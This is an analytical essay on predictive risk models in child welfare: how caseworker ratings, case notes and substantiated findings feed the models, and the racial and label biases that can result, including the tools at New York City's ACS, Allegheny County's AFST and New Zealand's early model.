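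The comparison with the old criteria is the best of these arguments, since the agency has to choose 3,000 cases somehow and a crude rule can be biased too. The checks on racial bias are less reassuring, because a model can rank children equally well within each group and still flag far more harmless families in one of them. If Black families have longer histories because people report them more often, giving similar predictions to children with similar histories will also preserve that difference.

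ACS has not studied whether the extra reviews change what happens to families. Kaufman said an experiment was not feasible. Without one, the agency could still compare cases that barely qualified for review with cases that barely missed it.

ACS has gone from two predictive models to five, according to *Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026), a conference paper based on more than 1,200 pages of documents and 39 interviews with 12 Black parents. Defector counted six algorithms. The city's latest disclosure also lists six tools, but one forecasts caseloads by borough and does not score families. The other five are listed below. In New York, an "indicated" investigation is one that substantiates maltreatment.

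| Model | First used | What it predicts | How ACS uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol | May 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | Choosing cases for review |
| Prevention Score Card | September 2021 | An indicated investigation within 24 months of starting services | Comparing service providers whose families have similar risks |
| Housing Prioritization | April 2023 | An application for a homeless shelter within 12 months | Helping to allocate 100 housing vouchers |
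| Service Utilization | January 2025 | An indicated investigation within 24 months of leaving services | Finding low-risk families who have been in services for a long time |
| Family Team Conference | February 2025 | An indicated investigation within 24 months | Deciding which planning meetings need a specialist |

These are probably not the same five that Washington counted. The paper mentions a model that identifies families unlikely to need further involvement. That matches a model on the city's 2023 list that helped managers decide which investigations to close early, and that model is missing from the latest list.

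Washington argues that zip code, use of services and case history act as proxies for race in the model the paper studies. The interviews show what some parents believe they experienced, including coercion during domestic violence investigations. But they covered only 12 parents, who could not see their scores, so they cannot establish what the model caused. Several parents said that being flagged had moved them up the queue for public housing. Where a high score brings a voucher, families with no agency records may miss out, so being more visible to the agency does not always disadvantage a family.

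### The case for using more data

Allegheny County wanted to "make decisions based on as much information as possible", according to a 2018 evaluation of the AFST. It had good reason to, because a caller may know very little. A neighbor who hears shouting through a wall cannot tell the screener that the child had five earlier referrals or that the father has just left jail. Without those facts, the model would give that child much the same score as any other child whose neighbor heard shouting, and the county might close the referral.

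Screeners could already look up facts such as behavioral health history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of how screeners responded to faulty scores, reports that they had access to hundreds of data elements. If the county removed behavioral health history from the model, a screener could still find it in the database and give it any weight, whereas the model at least gives it the same weight every time.

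Drawing predictors automatically from agency records also avoids a weakness of questionnaires. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) points out that two workers may describe the same household differently and so produce different scores. The AFST takes most of its predictors directly from agency databases, so a family's recorded jail history does not depend on the call screener, though it may still depend on the decisions of individual police officers.

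Deleting data indiscriminately could also make a model less fair by worsening stereotyping. A model with little information about individual families has to rely on averages, and in the two-district example, using the average for the North meant treating everyone who lived there with the same suspicion. Good information about each household would let the model separate the safe families in a poor neighborhood from the dangerous ones.

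The retraining results weaken the case for using particular databases more than the case for using rich data in general. If juvenile probation records were keeping the county from missing many children, removing them should have lowered the AUC by more than 0.002, a difference small enough that chance might explain it. The records most likely added little because other variables already contained the same information. For example, a teenager on probation often comes from a family with earlier referrals. If so, including the records would improve the county's ranking very slightly while visibly increasing the number of affected families it labels high risk.

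But the auditors removed only some of the data. The retrained models still included the family's child welfare history, so their results are not evidence that a model limited to the current allegation would do as well. AUC is also an average over the whole ranking, and a change that barely affects AUC could still move children across the threshold of 18, where the tool has the most influence. The auditors showed that fewer families with juvenile probation records crossed that threshold after the change. To tell whether the county would have missed more children, one would also need to know how many of the families who dropped below the threshold later had a child removed, and preferably how many had a child seriously hurt.

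On the present evidence, a developer who wants to keep the juvenile probation, behavioral health or "ever in" variables should have to show what they contribute. The ACLU notes more generally that several models can be about equally accurate while using different data and flagging different families. Choosing between them is then a policy decision, which a county can make openly before the developers settle on a model. The argument is weaker for recent referrals, since the audit did not test the effect of removing them.

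### Keeping race for audits

Developers who leave race out of a model still need it in a separate file to check the model for racial gaps. In the two-district example, an auditor without race data would see only that predictions are higher in the North, and could not calculate the averages of 16.8% and 13.2% or ask where the gap comes from. If Allegheny County had not recorded race, the ACLU and HRDAG could not have found the difference between 27% and 9% in juvenile probation records, or tested how far deleting variables narrows the racial gap. ACS also needs race data to compare its model's performance across groups.

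The county's race field is crude, since it counts a household as Black if any member is Black, and staff may record race inconsistently. Families with good reason to distrust an agency may not want to tell it their race. Storing the field where neither the model nor the screener can use it reduces the risk of misuse but does not eliminate it.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* reports that the auditors of the South American system recommended that the agency record children's indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only and disclose which variables acted as proxies. No one was required to publish the audit, and its findings appeared six years later.

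## Caseworker judgements as predictors, and factors left out

Many of the numbers in a child welfare database start as a caseworker's opinion, unlike jail bookings and clinic bills, which are recorded whatever the caseworker thinks of the family. Since the 1980s, American agencies have had caseworkers fill in structured risk assessments, which are forms for rating a family on fixed items such as the parent's stress or the safety of the home. The aim was to make every worker consider the same things. The forms also left agencies with decades of scores that developers can use directly in a model.

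One such form is the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), which more than 30 states have adopted, according to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022). Investigators rate risk from 0 (none) to 5 (high). An overall rating of 3 or more leads to a full investigation, including interviews with the child and the caretaker. A rating of 2 or less leads to a review of past records and a few calls, and nobody has to see the child. A low rating therefore leads to little new evidence that could contradict it.

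### From an impression to a number

Suppose a caseworker visits a mother twice in one week. The first time, nobody answers because the mother is working a late shift. The second time, the mother talks through a half-open door, complains that a previous caseworker lied about her in court, and refuses to sign a release for her medical records. The caseworker gives her a 4 on the WARM item "cooperation with agency", where a higher number means more risk. A colleague who knew about the shift and the court case might have given her a 2.

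The structured data include a caseworker's rating of 4 but not the reasons for it. Developers put the rating in a column next to the child's age, and the fitting procedure handles both columns in the same way, even though the rating, unlike the age, can depend on which caseworker entered it.

If workers' errors were random, they would mostly make the rating less informative and reduce its weight in the model. Errors that follow a pattern are the ones that harm fairness. In another invented example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 families, and in each group 200 parents refuse help that their children need. Children are in danger in 30% of those families and in 5% of the rest, or 100 families per group. Workers correctly rate all the parents who refuse needed help as uncooperative. In group B, they also give that rating to another 200 parents who are only wary of officials or hard to reach.

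| Group | Rated uncooperative | Of these, child in danger | Rated cooperative | Of these, child in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | 800 | 40 |
| B | 400 | 70 | 600 | 30 |

A model that uses only this rating gives every "uncooperative" family a probability of about 22% (130 of 600) and every other family 5% (70 of 1,400). Its average prediction is 8.3% for group A and 11.7% for group B, although the true rate is 10% in both. It also underestimates the risk for the 200 "uncooperative" families in group A, where the risk is highest.

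An auditor with an independent record of harm could catch this, because danger is present in 30% of the cases rated uncooperative in group A and only 17.5% of those in group B. This check can fail if the outcome label is also a caseworker's decision, since a worker who found the mother hostile may have substantiated the case partly for that reason.

Saxena and colleagues cite research showing that caseworkers' impressions of risk vary widely and depend partly on the race and gender of both the worker and the family. They also note that American caseworkers have been in the job for less than two years on average. These findings don't measure the size of the error in any particular agency's ratings.

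### What the WARM ratings measured

Saxena and colleagues reanalyzed 2,000 cases from Washington State. State researchers had assembled the data about two decades earlier to study why workers decline to substantiate referrals. Each case had WARM ratings and numerical codes based on the caseworker's written narrative. For example, the code for physical abuse to the head ranged from 1 (no marks) to 6 (permanent disability or death).

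The team first looked for contradictions between the narrative and the form. They counted a case if the narrative described a clear risk that the form rated "no risk", or if the narrative explicitly ruled out a risk that the form rated at 3 or more. The first percentage in the table is a share of the cases whose narratives described the risk, and the second is a share of the cases whose narratives did not.

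| Item | Risk in the narrative, "no risk" on the form | No risk in the narrative, 3 or more on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home environment | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic stress or hardship | 27.2% | Not given |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Negative emotional condition of the child | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Caregiver doesn't recognize the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect self | 2.3% | 45.4% |

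Some of the largest gaps in the first column concern housing and money. A model trained only on the forms would have no indication that the home was dangerous in nearly a third of the cases where the worker had described it as unsafe.

The team points out that these percentages are not error rates for WARM, because the same worker produced both records and either could be wrong. A worker might rate sexual abuse as high risk on the form and then write that the child is now safe because the mother has acted to protect her. Workers may also have completed the two records at different times. The 45% figure may be due to the fact that toddlers cannot protect themselves, whether or not anyone threatens them.

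The team then used logistic regression to predict the overall risk rating from the WARM items. The model correctly classified 87% of the low-risk cases and 80% of the high-risk ones. Cooperation with the agency had the largest positive weight (0.42), followed by the main caretaker's nurturance (0.39) and stress (0.34).

Since e^0.42 is about 1.52, one extra point for poor cooperation multiplies the odds of a high overall rating by 1.52. A family that starts at a 30% probability rises to 39%. But a bad impression usually affects more than one rating. Saxena and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 or more between the cooperation rating and other subjective ratings of the parent's care. If a tense first visit adds one point each for cooperation, nurturance and stress, the odds more than triple, and the same family's probability rises from 30% to 58%. The model counts the three points as separate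 evidence, although they may all come from one conversation.

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* concludes that WARM measures how parents respond to a caseworker's intervention, not whether the intervention works. A mother who turns down a parenting class gets a worse rating even if the class would not have helped her child. The paper also cites research that links parents' engagement to a worker's listening, reliability and respect for diversity, yet the form records engagement as a trait of the parent. The cooperation item comes from the Family Risk Scales, published in 1987, and its association with repeat abuse remains unknown.

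The regression cannot fill that gap, because its outcome is the overall rating on the same form. It shows how workers reach a judgment, not which children later came to harm. The ranking of the items is also uncertain, since the margin of error for cooperation (0.25 to 0.59) falls within the one for nurturance (0.15 to 0.64). Poor cooperation may well be informative, because a parent who will not let anyone see a child sometimes has something to hide, and earlier studies link families' engagement to whether abuse recurs. To find out how much of the rating is about the child, researchers would have to compare it with an outcome the caseworker did not decide, such as later hospital treatment for injuries.

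### Ratings that set a payment

Caseworkers may also have reasons to enter a number they do not believe. The CANS assessment of children's needs and strengths has 104 items in eight domains, and its designers meant it to help the people around a child discuss the child's needs. In Wisconsin, a program now uses the answers to recommend which mental health services a foster child gets, which of five levels of foster care the child needs, and how much the state pays the foster parents.

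*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes the effects at a private agency under contract to the state. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 team meetings, and the two researchers interviewed 20 staff members. Foster parents describe the child's behavior, the caseworker enters the scores, and foster parents are paid more for a child with greater needs. One supervisor said that foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child would demand $1,500 for the next. Caseworkers themselves raised scores to keep good foster parents from giving up a child. A consultant described a child who became severely ill every holiday season. The form covers only the past 30 days, so staff "edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs," she said.

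Staff also changed the scores when the program recommended a residential center that had no free beds, so that the scores fit a group home or foster home instead. A model that used this agency's CANS data to predict which children would do badly would therefore partly reflect foster parents' bargaining and the number of vacant beds.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said that CANS had made social work practice worse. But most of them were experienced supervisors or consultants at one agency, and nobody counted how many scores had been changed or by how much. The same staff preferred 7ei, a tool the agency had built itself. With 7ei, the team discusses seven areas of a child's life, including relationships and the caregiver's capacity, and one trained member does the scoring. Supervisors use it to follow a case over time. The design removes some of the reasons to inflate a score, but interviews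 alone cannot show that its ratings are more accurate.

### Case notes as a richer source

If a form doesn't record the reasons behind a rating, one remedy is to give the model the notes caseworkers write after most calls and visits. Computers can now search and classify these notes in bulk.

Caseworkers' notes contain much that forms leave out. In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) analyzed 12,391 notes on 462 families from an agency in the Midwest. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and steered it with seed words such as "drug", "support", "rent" and "court". Of the 19 topics it produced, four concerned risks in the family and four concerned strengths and progress. Three were about money, housing and other resources, and eight were about procedure,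 such as court dates, missed calls, visit logistics and friction between parents and caseworkers. The researchers chose the seed words, so these counts partly reflect what they were looking for.

In one note, a mother's partner has kicked down her apartment door. The caseworker calls the rental company to ask about moving her, but nothing is available until September. On a form, this might become a high rating for an unsafe home, which would leave out the caseworker's attempt to move her and the lack of apartments.

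It is less clear whether this detail improves predictions. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) studied 277 families that an agency was trying to reunite with their children. They trained 14 models on different combinations of topics from the notes and scores from two assessments. Caseworkers rate a family from −3 to +2 on the North Carolina Family Assessment Scale, and parents rate their own attitudes from 1 to 10 on the Adult Adolescent Parenting Inventory. The models predicted whether the child would go home, and more than 80% of the children did.

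| Best model using | Overall accuracy | Correctly identified children who did not go home | Wrongly predicted that a child would not go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' self-ratings | 86.4% | 16.7% | 2.6% |
| Caseworkers' ratings | 80.6% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| Topics from case notes | 70.2% | 35.7% | 22.9% |

The high accuracy in the first row means little, since a model that predicted every child would go home would be just as accurate. Moon and colleagues conclude that the ratings are largely irrelevant to the outcome and that notes are also unsuitable for prediction, partly because a coin toss would identify half of the children who did not go home.

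That reads too much into a small test. Judging by the percentages, the first model identified one of six children who did not go home and the notes model five of 14, so one or two different families would change the results noticeably. The coin toss is also a poor comparison, because it would wrongly predict that half of the children who did go home would not, while the notes model made that mistake for 23%. The study does show that these models would be useless for deciding a real case, but it is too small to show that ratings or notes contain no information.

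When the researchers read the notes, they found that two caseworkers had described the same kind of car ride to a parental visit differently. One recorded the children's emotions, and the other recorded only the logistics. If a model learns to associate words for distress with failed reunions, its prediction for a family will depend on which caseworker wrote the notes.

### Racial bias in tools that read notes

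Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) ran a far larger test in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, using 3.1 million notes that workers in one unnamed American county wrote between about 2010 and November 2020. NLP, or natural language processing, is the analysis of text by computer. The team, which included Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build the AFST, first compared the notes on Black and white families.

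Neither Black nor white families consistently had more text written about them. Notes on Black families contained words such as "belt", "bus" and "shelter" unusually often, while notes on white families favored "heroin", "anxiety" and "therapist". These differences probably reflect why families came to the county's attention. Other differences look more like style. Notes on Black families were more likely to contain "whooped" where others had "spanked", often because the writer was quoting someone. A model could use such words as a proxy for race.

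The team then added text to the county's hotline screening model, which predicts removal within two years. They started with 818 predictors from the county's databases and added 1,000 words from notes written about the child in the previous year. They trained the model on 28,769 rows and tested it on 14,417, of which 4,133 had notes. In both versions they flagged the 25% of children with the highest scores.

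| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all children | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| AUC, children with notes | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| False positive rate, children with notes | 31.8% | 40.3% |
| Removed children missed, children with notes | 40.5% | 29.8% |
| Black–white gap in false positive rate, all children | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Black–white gap in false positive rate, children with notes | 2.7 points | 6.2 points |

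Field and colleagues found no evidence that text made the model more biased overall. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the model flagged shrank slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points.

The model treated the existence of notes as a sign of risk, so it flagged more of the children who had them, whether or not the county later removed the children. Because the team always flagged a quarter of all children, fewer children without notes were flagged. Among children with notes, the racial gap in false positives more than doubled. The model also missed fewer removals among Black children than among white children, and this gap grew from 0.9 to 4.4 points, so part of the change was better detection. Better detection is a benefit only if the removals were necessary, and the team acknowledged that removal may itself reflect racial bias.

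Bias was more consistent in software that finds people's names. A caseworker might use such a tool to search a long file for relatives who could take a child in an emergency. The team ran four tools on the notes and checked how many known clients' names each one found. All four did worse on Black clients' names. In notes from open cases, the weakest tool found 61% of Black clients' first names and 73% of white clients', while the best found 96% of Black clients' and 98% of white clients'. The tools tended to miss uncommon spellings.

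If a developer used one of these tools to count the supportive relatives in a file, Black families would appear to have fewer. An agency could avoid most of this problem by choosing the best tool, but only if someone had tested the tools on the agency's own notes. The team also tested software that links pronouns and descriptions to the right person, but the results were inconclusive, with only 80 notes in the held-out test.

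### Large language models

Researchers have begun to give notes to large language models, which can answer questions about a text without training on thousands of labeled examples. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian agency that wanted to know why some cases stayed open so long. They had 52,748 notes on 720 families. To keep the notes confidential, they ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on local computers.

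The model summarized each note, then answered yes or no to whether the summary showed progress on a given activity in the family's service plan, such as learning to control anger. Moon read 6,031 notes from 100 of the cases and answered the same question, consulting two colleagues at the agency about unclear ones. The team measured agreement between Moon and the model with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.60 for cases that lasted up to 145 days, 0.40 for those of 233 to 387 days, and 0.47 for the longest cases.

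This tool tracks progress and does not score risk, but if an agency used its answers as predictors, the errors would fall mostly on families with long cases. Even correct answers could mislead, because events in long cases often made the plan outdated. For example, a parent under house arrest could no longer leave home to see the child, so the notes stopped mentioning the planned visits. The tool would then give repeated "no" answers about progress, which would look like the parent's failure. A larger model would probably agree with human readers more often, but it would still have only the caseworker's account.

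### How the agency's effects become the family's

The note about the mother with the broken door at least mentioned the shortage of apartments. Most predictive models leave out such factors, although a 2020 review by Saxena and colleagues cites a study from San Diego County in which 70% of foster children's moves between placements resulted from policy or the system itself. Only three of the 28 publications on maltreatment risk in the review used a child's strengths as predictors.

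A model assigns the effect of a missing factor to whichever predictors happen to vary with it, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Suppose that removal (y) depends on a family characteristic (x) and an agency characteristic (w):

y = a + b·x + c·w + error

If developers fit the model without w, the expected weight on x is

b + c·d, where d = Cov(x, w) / Var(x).

Here d is the average change in w that goes with a one-unit increase in x. The weight on x is correct only if the omitted factor has no effect (c = 0) or is unrelated to x (d = 0). Logistic models do not follow this formula exactly, but they have the same problem.

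In an invented county with two offices, Eastside has 30 cases per worker and Westside has 10. Each extra case per worker raises the chance of removal by 0.4 percentage points, because a worker with no time to arrange help at home is quicker to ask for foster care. An uncooperative parent raises the chance by 2 points. Eastside's workers cancel visits and return calls late, and they rate three-quarters of parents as uncooperative, compared with a quarter at Westside.

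| Office | Rated uncooperative | Removed | Rated cooperative | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside (30 cases per worker) | 750 | 120 (16%) | 250 | 35 (14%) |
| Westside (10 cases per worker) | 250 | 20 (8%) | 750 | 45 (6%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 80 (8%) |

Within each office, an uncooperative rating is associated with a difference of 2 points. A model without caseloads uses only the bottom row and gives the rating a weight of 6 points. The formula accounts for the other 4. The average caseload is 25 for parents rated uncooperative and 15 for the rest, so d is 10, and 10 × 0.4 = 4. Understaffing at Eastside therefore produces two-thirds of the apparent effect of uncooperative parents.

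Leaving out a family's strengths can cause a similar bias. If a grandmother living downstairs makes a child safer but the model has no record of her, it gives the family the same probability as an otherwise identical family that is isolated. If such help is more common in one ethnic group, the model will overstate the danger to children in that group. A rating for "family support" would help, but a caseworker would have to supply it, and it would be as open to error as the rating for cooperation.

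### When a forecast can do without causes

A common reply is that a model can predict removals from variables that don't cause them, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm. This is correct for some purposes. In the invented county, the true average removal rates for the two ratings are 14% and 8%. An official who only wants to estimate how many foster homes the county will need next year can safely use these rates as long as caseloads and rating habits stay the same.

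The reply fails if conditions change. If Eastside hires enough staff to bring its caseload down to 10, removals there fall to 8% for uncooperative families and 6% for cooperative ones, but the model still predicts 14% and 8%. The reply also fails for comparisons between families from different offices. The model predicts a higher removal rate for uncooperative Westside families (14%) than for cooperative Eastside families (8%), but the actual rate is higher for the Eastside families. And it fails when someone treats the score as a fact about the parents, for example by ordering them into a class when the office needed another caseworker. Saxena and colleagues reject the reply for child welfare in general because experts still disagree about which data, models and outcomes to use. That disagreement is a good reason for caution about a particular model, but it does not rule out forecasts for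 planning.

If developers simply add caseload to the model, a family will get a higher score for having a busy caseworker. They could instead include caseload when they fit the model, then set it to the same value for everyone when they calculate scores. If they set it to 20 cases per worker, every cooperative family in the county would get 10% and every uncooperative one 12%. These scores predict actual removals less well because they deliberately leave out the effect of staffing.

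This works only if the estimated effect of caseload is correct. If unrecorded addiction is also more common among Eastside's families, the estimate will include some of the resulting danger, and fixing caseload at 20 will remove that part from the model's predictions. Changes in staffing unrelated to the families, such as a caseworker's retirement, would give a better estimate.

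## Substantiated maltreatment as the outcome to predict

An outcome label can contain the same kinds of error as a predictor. Substantiated maltreatment is a common label. New York City's severe-harm model uses a narrow version of it, and an early model in New Zealand counted maltreatment of any kind. The choice makes sense because a substantiated finding is the closest thing in most agencies' files to a verdict on whether maltreatment happened. Findings are also much more common than deaths or serious injuries, so developers have enough cases to fit a model.

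### From a report to a finding

Maltreatment is substantiated only if someone reports it, the agency screens the report in, and an investigator concludes that the evidence meets the state's legal standard. Some states require only credible evidence, while others require proof that maltreatment more likely than not occurred. The same evidence may therefore lead to a finding in one state but not in another.

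Maltreatment can go unrecorded at every step. Nobody may call about a two-year-old who sees no doctor or teacher. A screener may close a vague report. A bruise may heal before the investigator arrives, or a frightened child may deny everything. A family that has done nothing wrong can have a false finding only if someone reports them, a screener sends an investigator, and the investigator makes a mistake, such as taking an accidental burn for a deliberate one or a bare kitchen for neglect.

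The University of Illinois School of Social Work (2010) describes a model by the social work researcher Brett Drake in which a finding of maltreatment depends on both harm and evidence. A badly hurt child can end up in the same category as an unharmed one if the investigator cannot show what happened. Cross and Casanueva (2009) tested the model on 4,515 children from a national survey of investigated families. Caseworkers' judgments of harm, risk and evidence each helped to predict a finding, and evidence was the strongest predictor. In *The Typology and Topography of Child Abuse and Neglect*, a study of one children's hospital, 65% of referred cases ended in a finding, compared with 47% in data for the whole United Kingdom and 44% in Ontario. This fits the model, because children who reach a hospital are more likely to have injuries that a doctor can document.

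Some influences on substantiation have little to do with the child. Keddell (2016), in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, cites American research in which agencies were less likely to substantiate when they could offer services without a finding, so some workers may substantiate a report to get a family help. Substantiation also varies by place. According to the Carsey Institute's *Reported Child Abuse Claims Often Difficult to Prove*, 35% of investigated older children in rural America had a substantiated report, compared with 23% in cities.

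Developers then have to turn the finding into a 1 or a 0. Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, followed federal practice and counted "indicated or reason to suspect" as substantiated, so their 1s include cases with different degrees of certainty. Some places keep a middle category of "suspected" maltreatment, according to Trocmé, Knoke and colleagues (2009) in *Differentiating between substantiated, suspected, and unsubstantiated maltreatment in Canada*. In Australia's Northern Territory, a finding can mean just that a child is likely to be harmed, according to *The link between hearing impairment and child maltreatment among Aboriginal children*, so a model trained on such findings is partly predicting other people's predictions of harm.

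### The label equation

Three quantities determine how often the label appears in a group of children. Let p be the share of children who are truly maltreated, s the chance that the agency records a finding for a maltreated child, and f the chance that it records one for a child who was not maltreated. Then

P(label) = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose that 10% of children are maltreated in each of two groups. In group A, s is 0.4 and f is 0.01, so 0.04 + 0.009 = 4.9% of children receive the label. In group B, s is 0.6 and f is 0.03, so 0.06 + 0.027 = 8.7% do. The table below uses invented numbers to show one way this could happen, with 1,000 children in each group.

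| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Maltreated children | 100 | 100 |
| Reported | 60 | 90 |
| Investigated | 48 | 72 |
| Substantiated | 40 | 60 |
| Children not maltreated | 900 | 900 |
| Reported | 45 | 135 |
| Investigated | 30 | 90 |
| Substantiated | 9 | 27 |
| All children with a finding | 49 | 87 |

The agency treats both groups the same. In each group, staff investigate 80% of the reported children who were maltreated and two-thirds of those who were not, and investigators substantiate the same shares in both. The whole difference between the groups comes from the people who call the hotline, who report more of group B's maltreated children and three times as many of its safe ones.

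Even when f is small, children who were not maltreated can account for a large share of findings because there are so many of them. In group B, only 3% of these children have a finding, but they make up 31% of the group's findings. In group A, they make up 18%.

Label error does less harm if it affects every family equally. The label rate can also be written as f + (s − f)·p, which rises with p whenever s is larger than f. If s were 0.5 and f were 0.02 for everyone, a group with 10% maltreatment would have a label rate of 6.8% and a group with 20% would have 11.6%. The label would miss half of all maltreatment and understate the difference between the groups, but it would still rank them correctly. Label bias arises when s or f differs between groups.

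### Why tests against the label miss the error

As in the earlier example of unnecessary removals, a model fitted to the records in the table could be perfectly calibrated to the label and still give misleading risk scores. It would rate group B about 1.8 times as risky as the other group (8.7% against 4.9%), although children in the two groups are equally likely to be maltreated. Testing the model on held-back records would not reveal the error, because the agency produced those records in the same way.

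Errors in the label can also raise a model's AUC. A crude model that used only a child's group, ranking everyone in group B above everyone in group A, would appear to predict risk because its AUC against the label would be 0.57. Its AUC against actual maltreatment would be exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Nor can an auditor work backward from the label. Solving the equation for p gives

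p = (P(label) − f) / (s − f)

An auditor who assumes that group A's error rates apply to both groups will calculate that 10% of children in group A and 19.7% in group B are maltreated. Using each group's own error rates instead gives 10% for both. The agency's records are equally consistent with both results, so the auditor needs another source for s and f.

Research on hotline reports can be circular in the same way. Child Trends, an American research organization, used substantiation rates in 2019 data to measure how accurately people report maltreatment, and found that mandatory reporting policies did not promote accurate reporting of neglect. But a low substantiation rate could mean that callers reported many safe families, or that investigators could not prove what the callers had seen.

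### Children with and without a finding

One way to test the label is to see whether children with a substantiated report later fare worse than those with an unsubstantiated one. In *Defining maltreatment according to substantiation*, a study of 806 children from four American sites, Hussey, Marshall and colleagues (2005) compared these two groups, using reports made between the ages of four and eight and ten measures of behavior and development at age eight. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure, either in simple averages or after adjusting for earlier functioning, earlier maltreatment and family background.

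*Time to Leave Substantiation Behind* (Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake, 2009) followed families from the National Survey of Child and Adolescent Well-Being, a national sample of families investigated in 1999 and 2000. Children with a substantiated finding were more likely to have another one later, but the difference faded once the researchers accounted for other features of the case. New findings were more common among children who lived in poverty or had developmental problems. Kohl and colleagues concluded that agencies should stop using substantiation to decide who gets services.

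These results do not prove that investigators' findings are random. Agencies may give more help to substantiated children, which could hide a real difference in harm, and Hussey and colleagues called for studies that account for services. Their sample was also small enough to miss modest differences, and all of its children were at high risk. The Administration for Children and Families' *Does Substantiation of Child Maltreatment Relate to Child Well-Being and Service Receipt* (2007) notes that children in unsubstantiated cases may also have been harmed, which could make them a flawed comparison group. Researchers have since tried to measure this problem in *The impact of contamination bias when replicating maltreatment effects*, using a later round of the same national survey. They classed a child without a finding as "contaminated" if a caregiver reported maltreatment in any interview.

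*Psychometric Evidence for Indirect Assessment of Child Abuse Risk* (2022) compared mothers who had a substantiated finding with other mothers in the same communities. The two groups did not differ substantially once the researchers accounted for social and economic background. The researchers suggested that substantiated families may simply be a selection from communities that officials watch closely.

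Together, the studies suggest that s is well below 1 among investigated children, and that a 0 in the label is weak evidence of safety. This matters most for tools that compare families already known to the agency, because substantiation seems to distinguish poorly among those families. It may be better at distinguishing them from families nobody has ever had reason to report.

### New Zealand's early model

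New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development commissioned a model to score children long before anyone called a hotline about them. *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013) linked benefit and child protection records for 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006. The team included Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who later developed the AFST. The model gave a child a new score whenever a caregiver started a benefit, changed benefits or changed partners before the child turned two. The label was any substantiated finding of neglect or of emotional, physical or sexual abuse by age five.

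The team tested 224 predictors and kept 132, and the resulting model had an AUC of 0.76. Among the tenth of benefit records with the highest scores, 47.8% of children later had a substantiated finding of maltreatment, compared with 1.7% in the lowest tenth. The team proposed offering high-scoring families voluntary help, such as home visits by nurses, before anyone had to investigate them. They reported that adding ethnicity would have barely changed the model's performance.

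Most of the findings were of emotional abuse or neglect. Findings of emotional abuse followed 10.6% of the benefit records, findings of neglect 6.4%, and findings of physical or sexual abuse 1.9%. About 15% of the records were followed by a finding of some kind, and about one in eight of those involved physical or sexual abuse. The model therefore learned mainly from the two categories that Keddell describes as the most ambiguous.

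The developers compared the model's accuracy with that of mammography. Philip Gillingham, a social work researcher at the University of Queensland, thought such comparisons with medicine were misleading. He used the New Zealand model as his main example in *Predictive Risk Modelling to Prevent Child Maltreatment and Other Adverse Outcomes* (Gillingham, 2015). A biopsy can show whether a woman with a suspicious mammogram has cancer, but no comparable test exists for maltreatment. In a guest blog post the same year, Gillingham pointed out that substantiated cases in New Zealand also included children thought to be at risk, siblings of maltreated children, and children with behavioral problems. He concluded that the model would be highly inaccurate and would label many more children as high risk than really were.

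In the equation's terms, Gillingham argues that f is too high. He is right that such cases make a finding a poor record of maltreatment, but his conclusion about numbers does not follow, because it leaves out s. In the invented example, 10% of the children in group A are maltreated but only 4.9% have the label, because missed cases outnumber false findings. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged that only a fraction of maltreated children ever have a finding. Counting siblings may also be reasonable in a program that offers help, since a child whose brother was beaten could well be in danger. It would be harder to defend in a model that informs a decision to investigate.

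Differences between offices are stronger evidence against using substantiation as the outcome. Keddell reports that the share of referrals ending in a finding of maltreatment ranged from 16.2% in Timaru to 54.1% in Taumarunui. Rates also differed widely between regions in 2010, and each region's rate was much the same four years later, which suggests lasting local habits. The 2014 figures for three areas show how hard such differences are to interpret.

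| Area | Children referred | Share of referrals substantiated | All children with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clendon | 9.4% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Ōtara | 4.7% | 45.3% | 2.1% |
| Wairoa | 11.3% | 18% | 2% |

Wairoa's office substantiated a much smaller share of its referrals than Ōtara's, but people in Wairoa referred more than twice as many children, and nearly the same share of all children ended up with a substantiated finding. Wairoa's residents may have reported more minor concerns, rather than its office being more lenient. Some of the variation that Keddell attributes to offices could therefore come from the people making referrals.

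A later New Zealand model, which scored all newborns, provides better evidence. The local office was its fourth most predictive variable, after findings on other children in the family, time spent on benefits and the caregiver's own history with the agency. The developers kept only variables that still mattered after accounting for the others, so Keddell argues that the office would have dropped out of the model if it reflected only differences in need. Need that the data didn't record could still explain some of the office's effect. Either way, the model can give two otherwise identical families different scores because they live near different offices.

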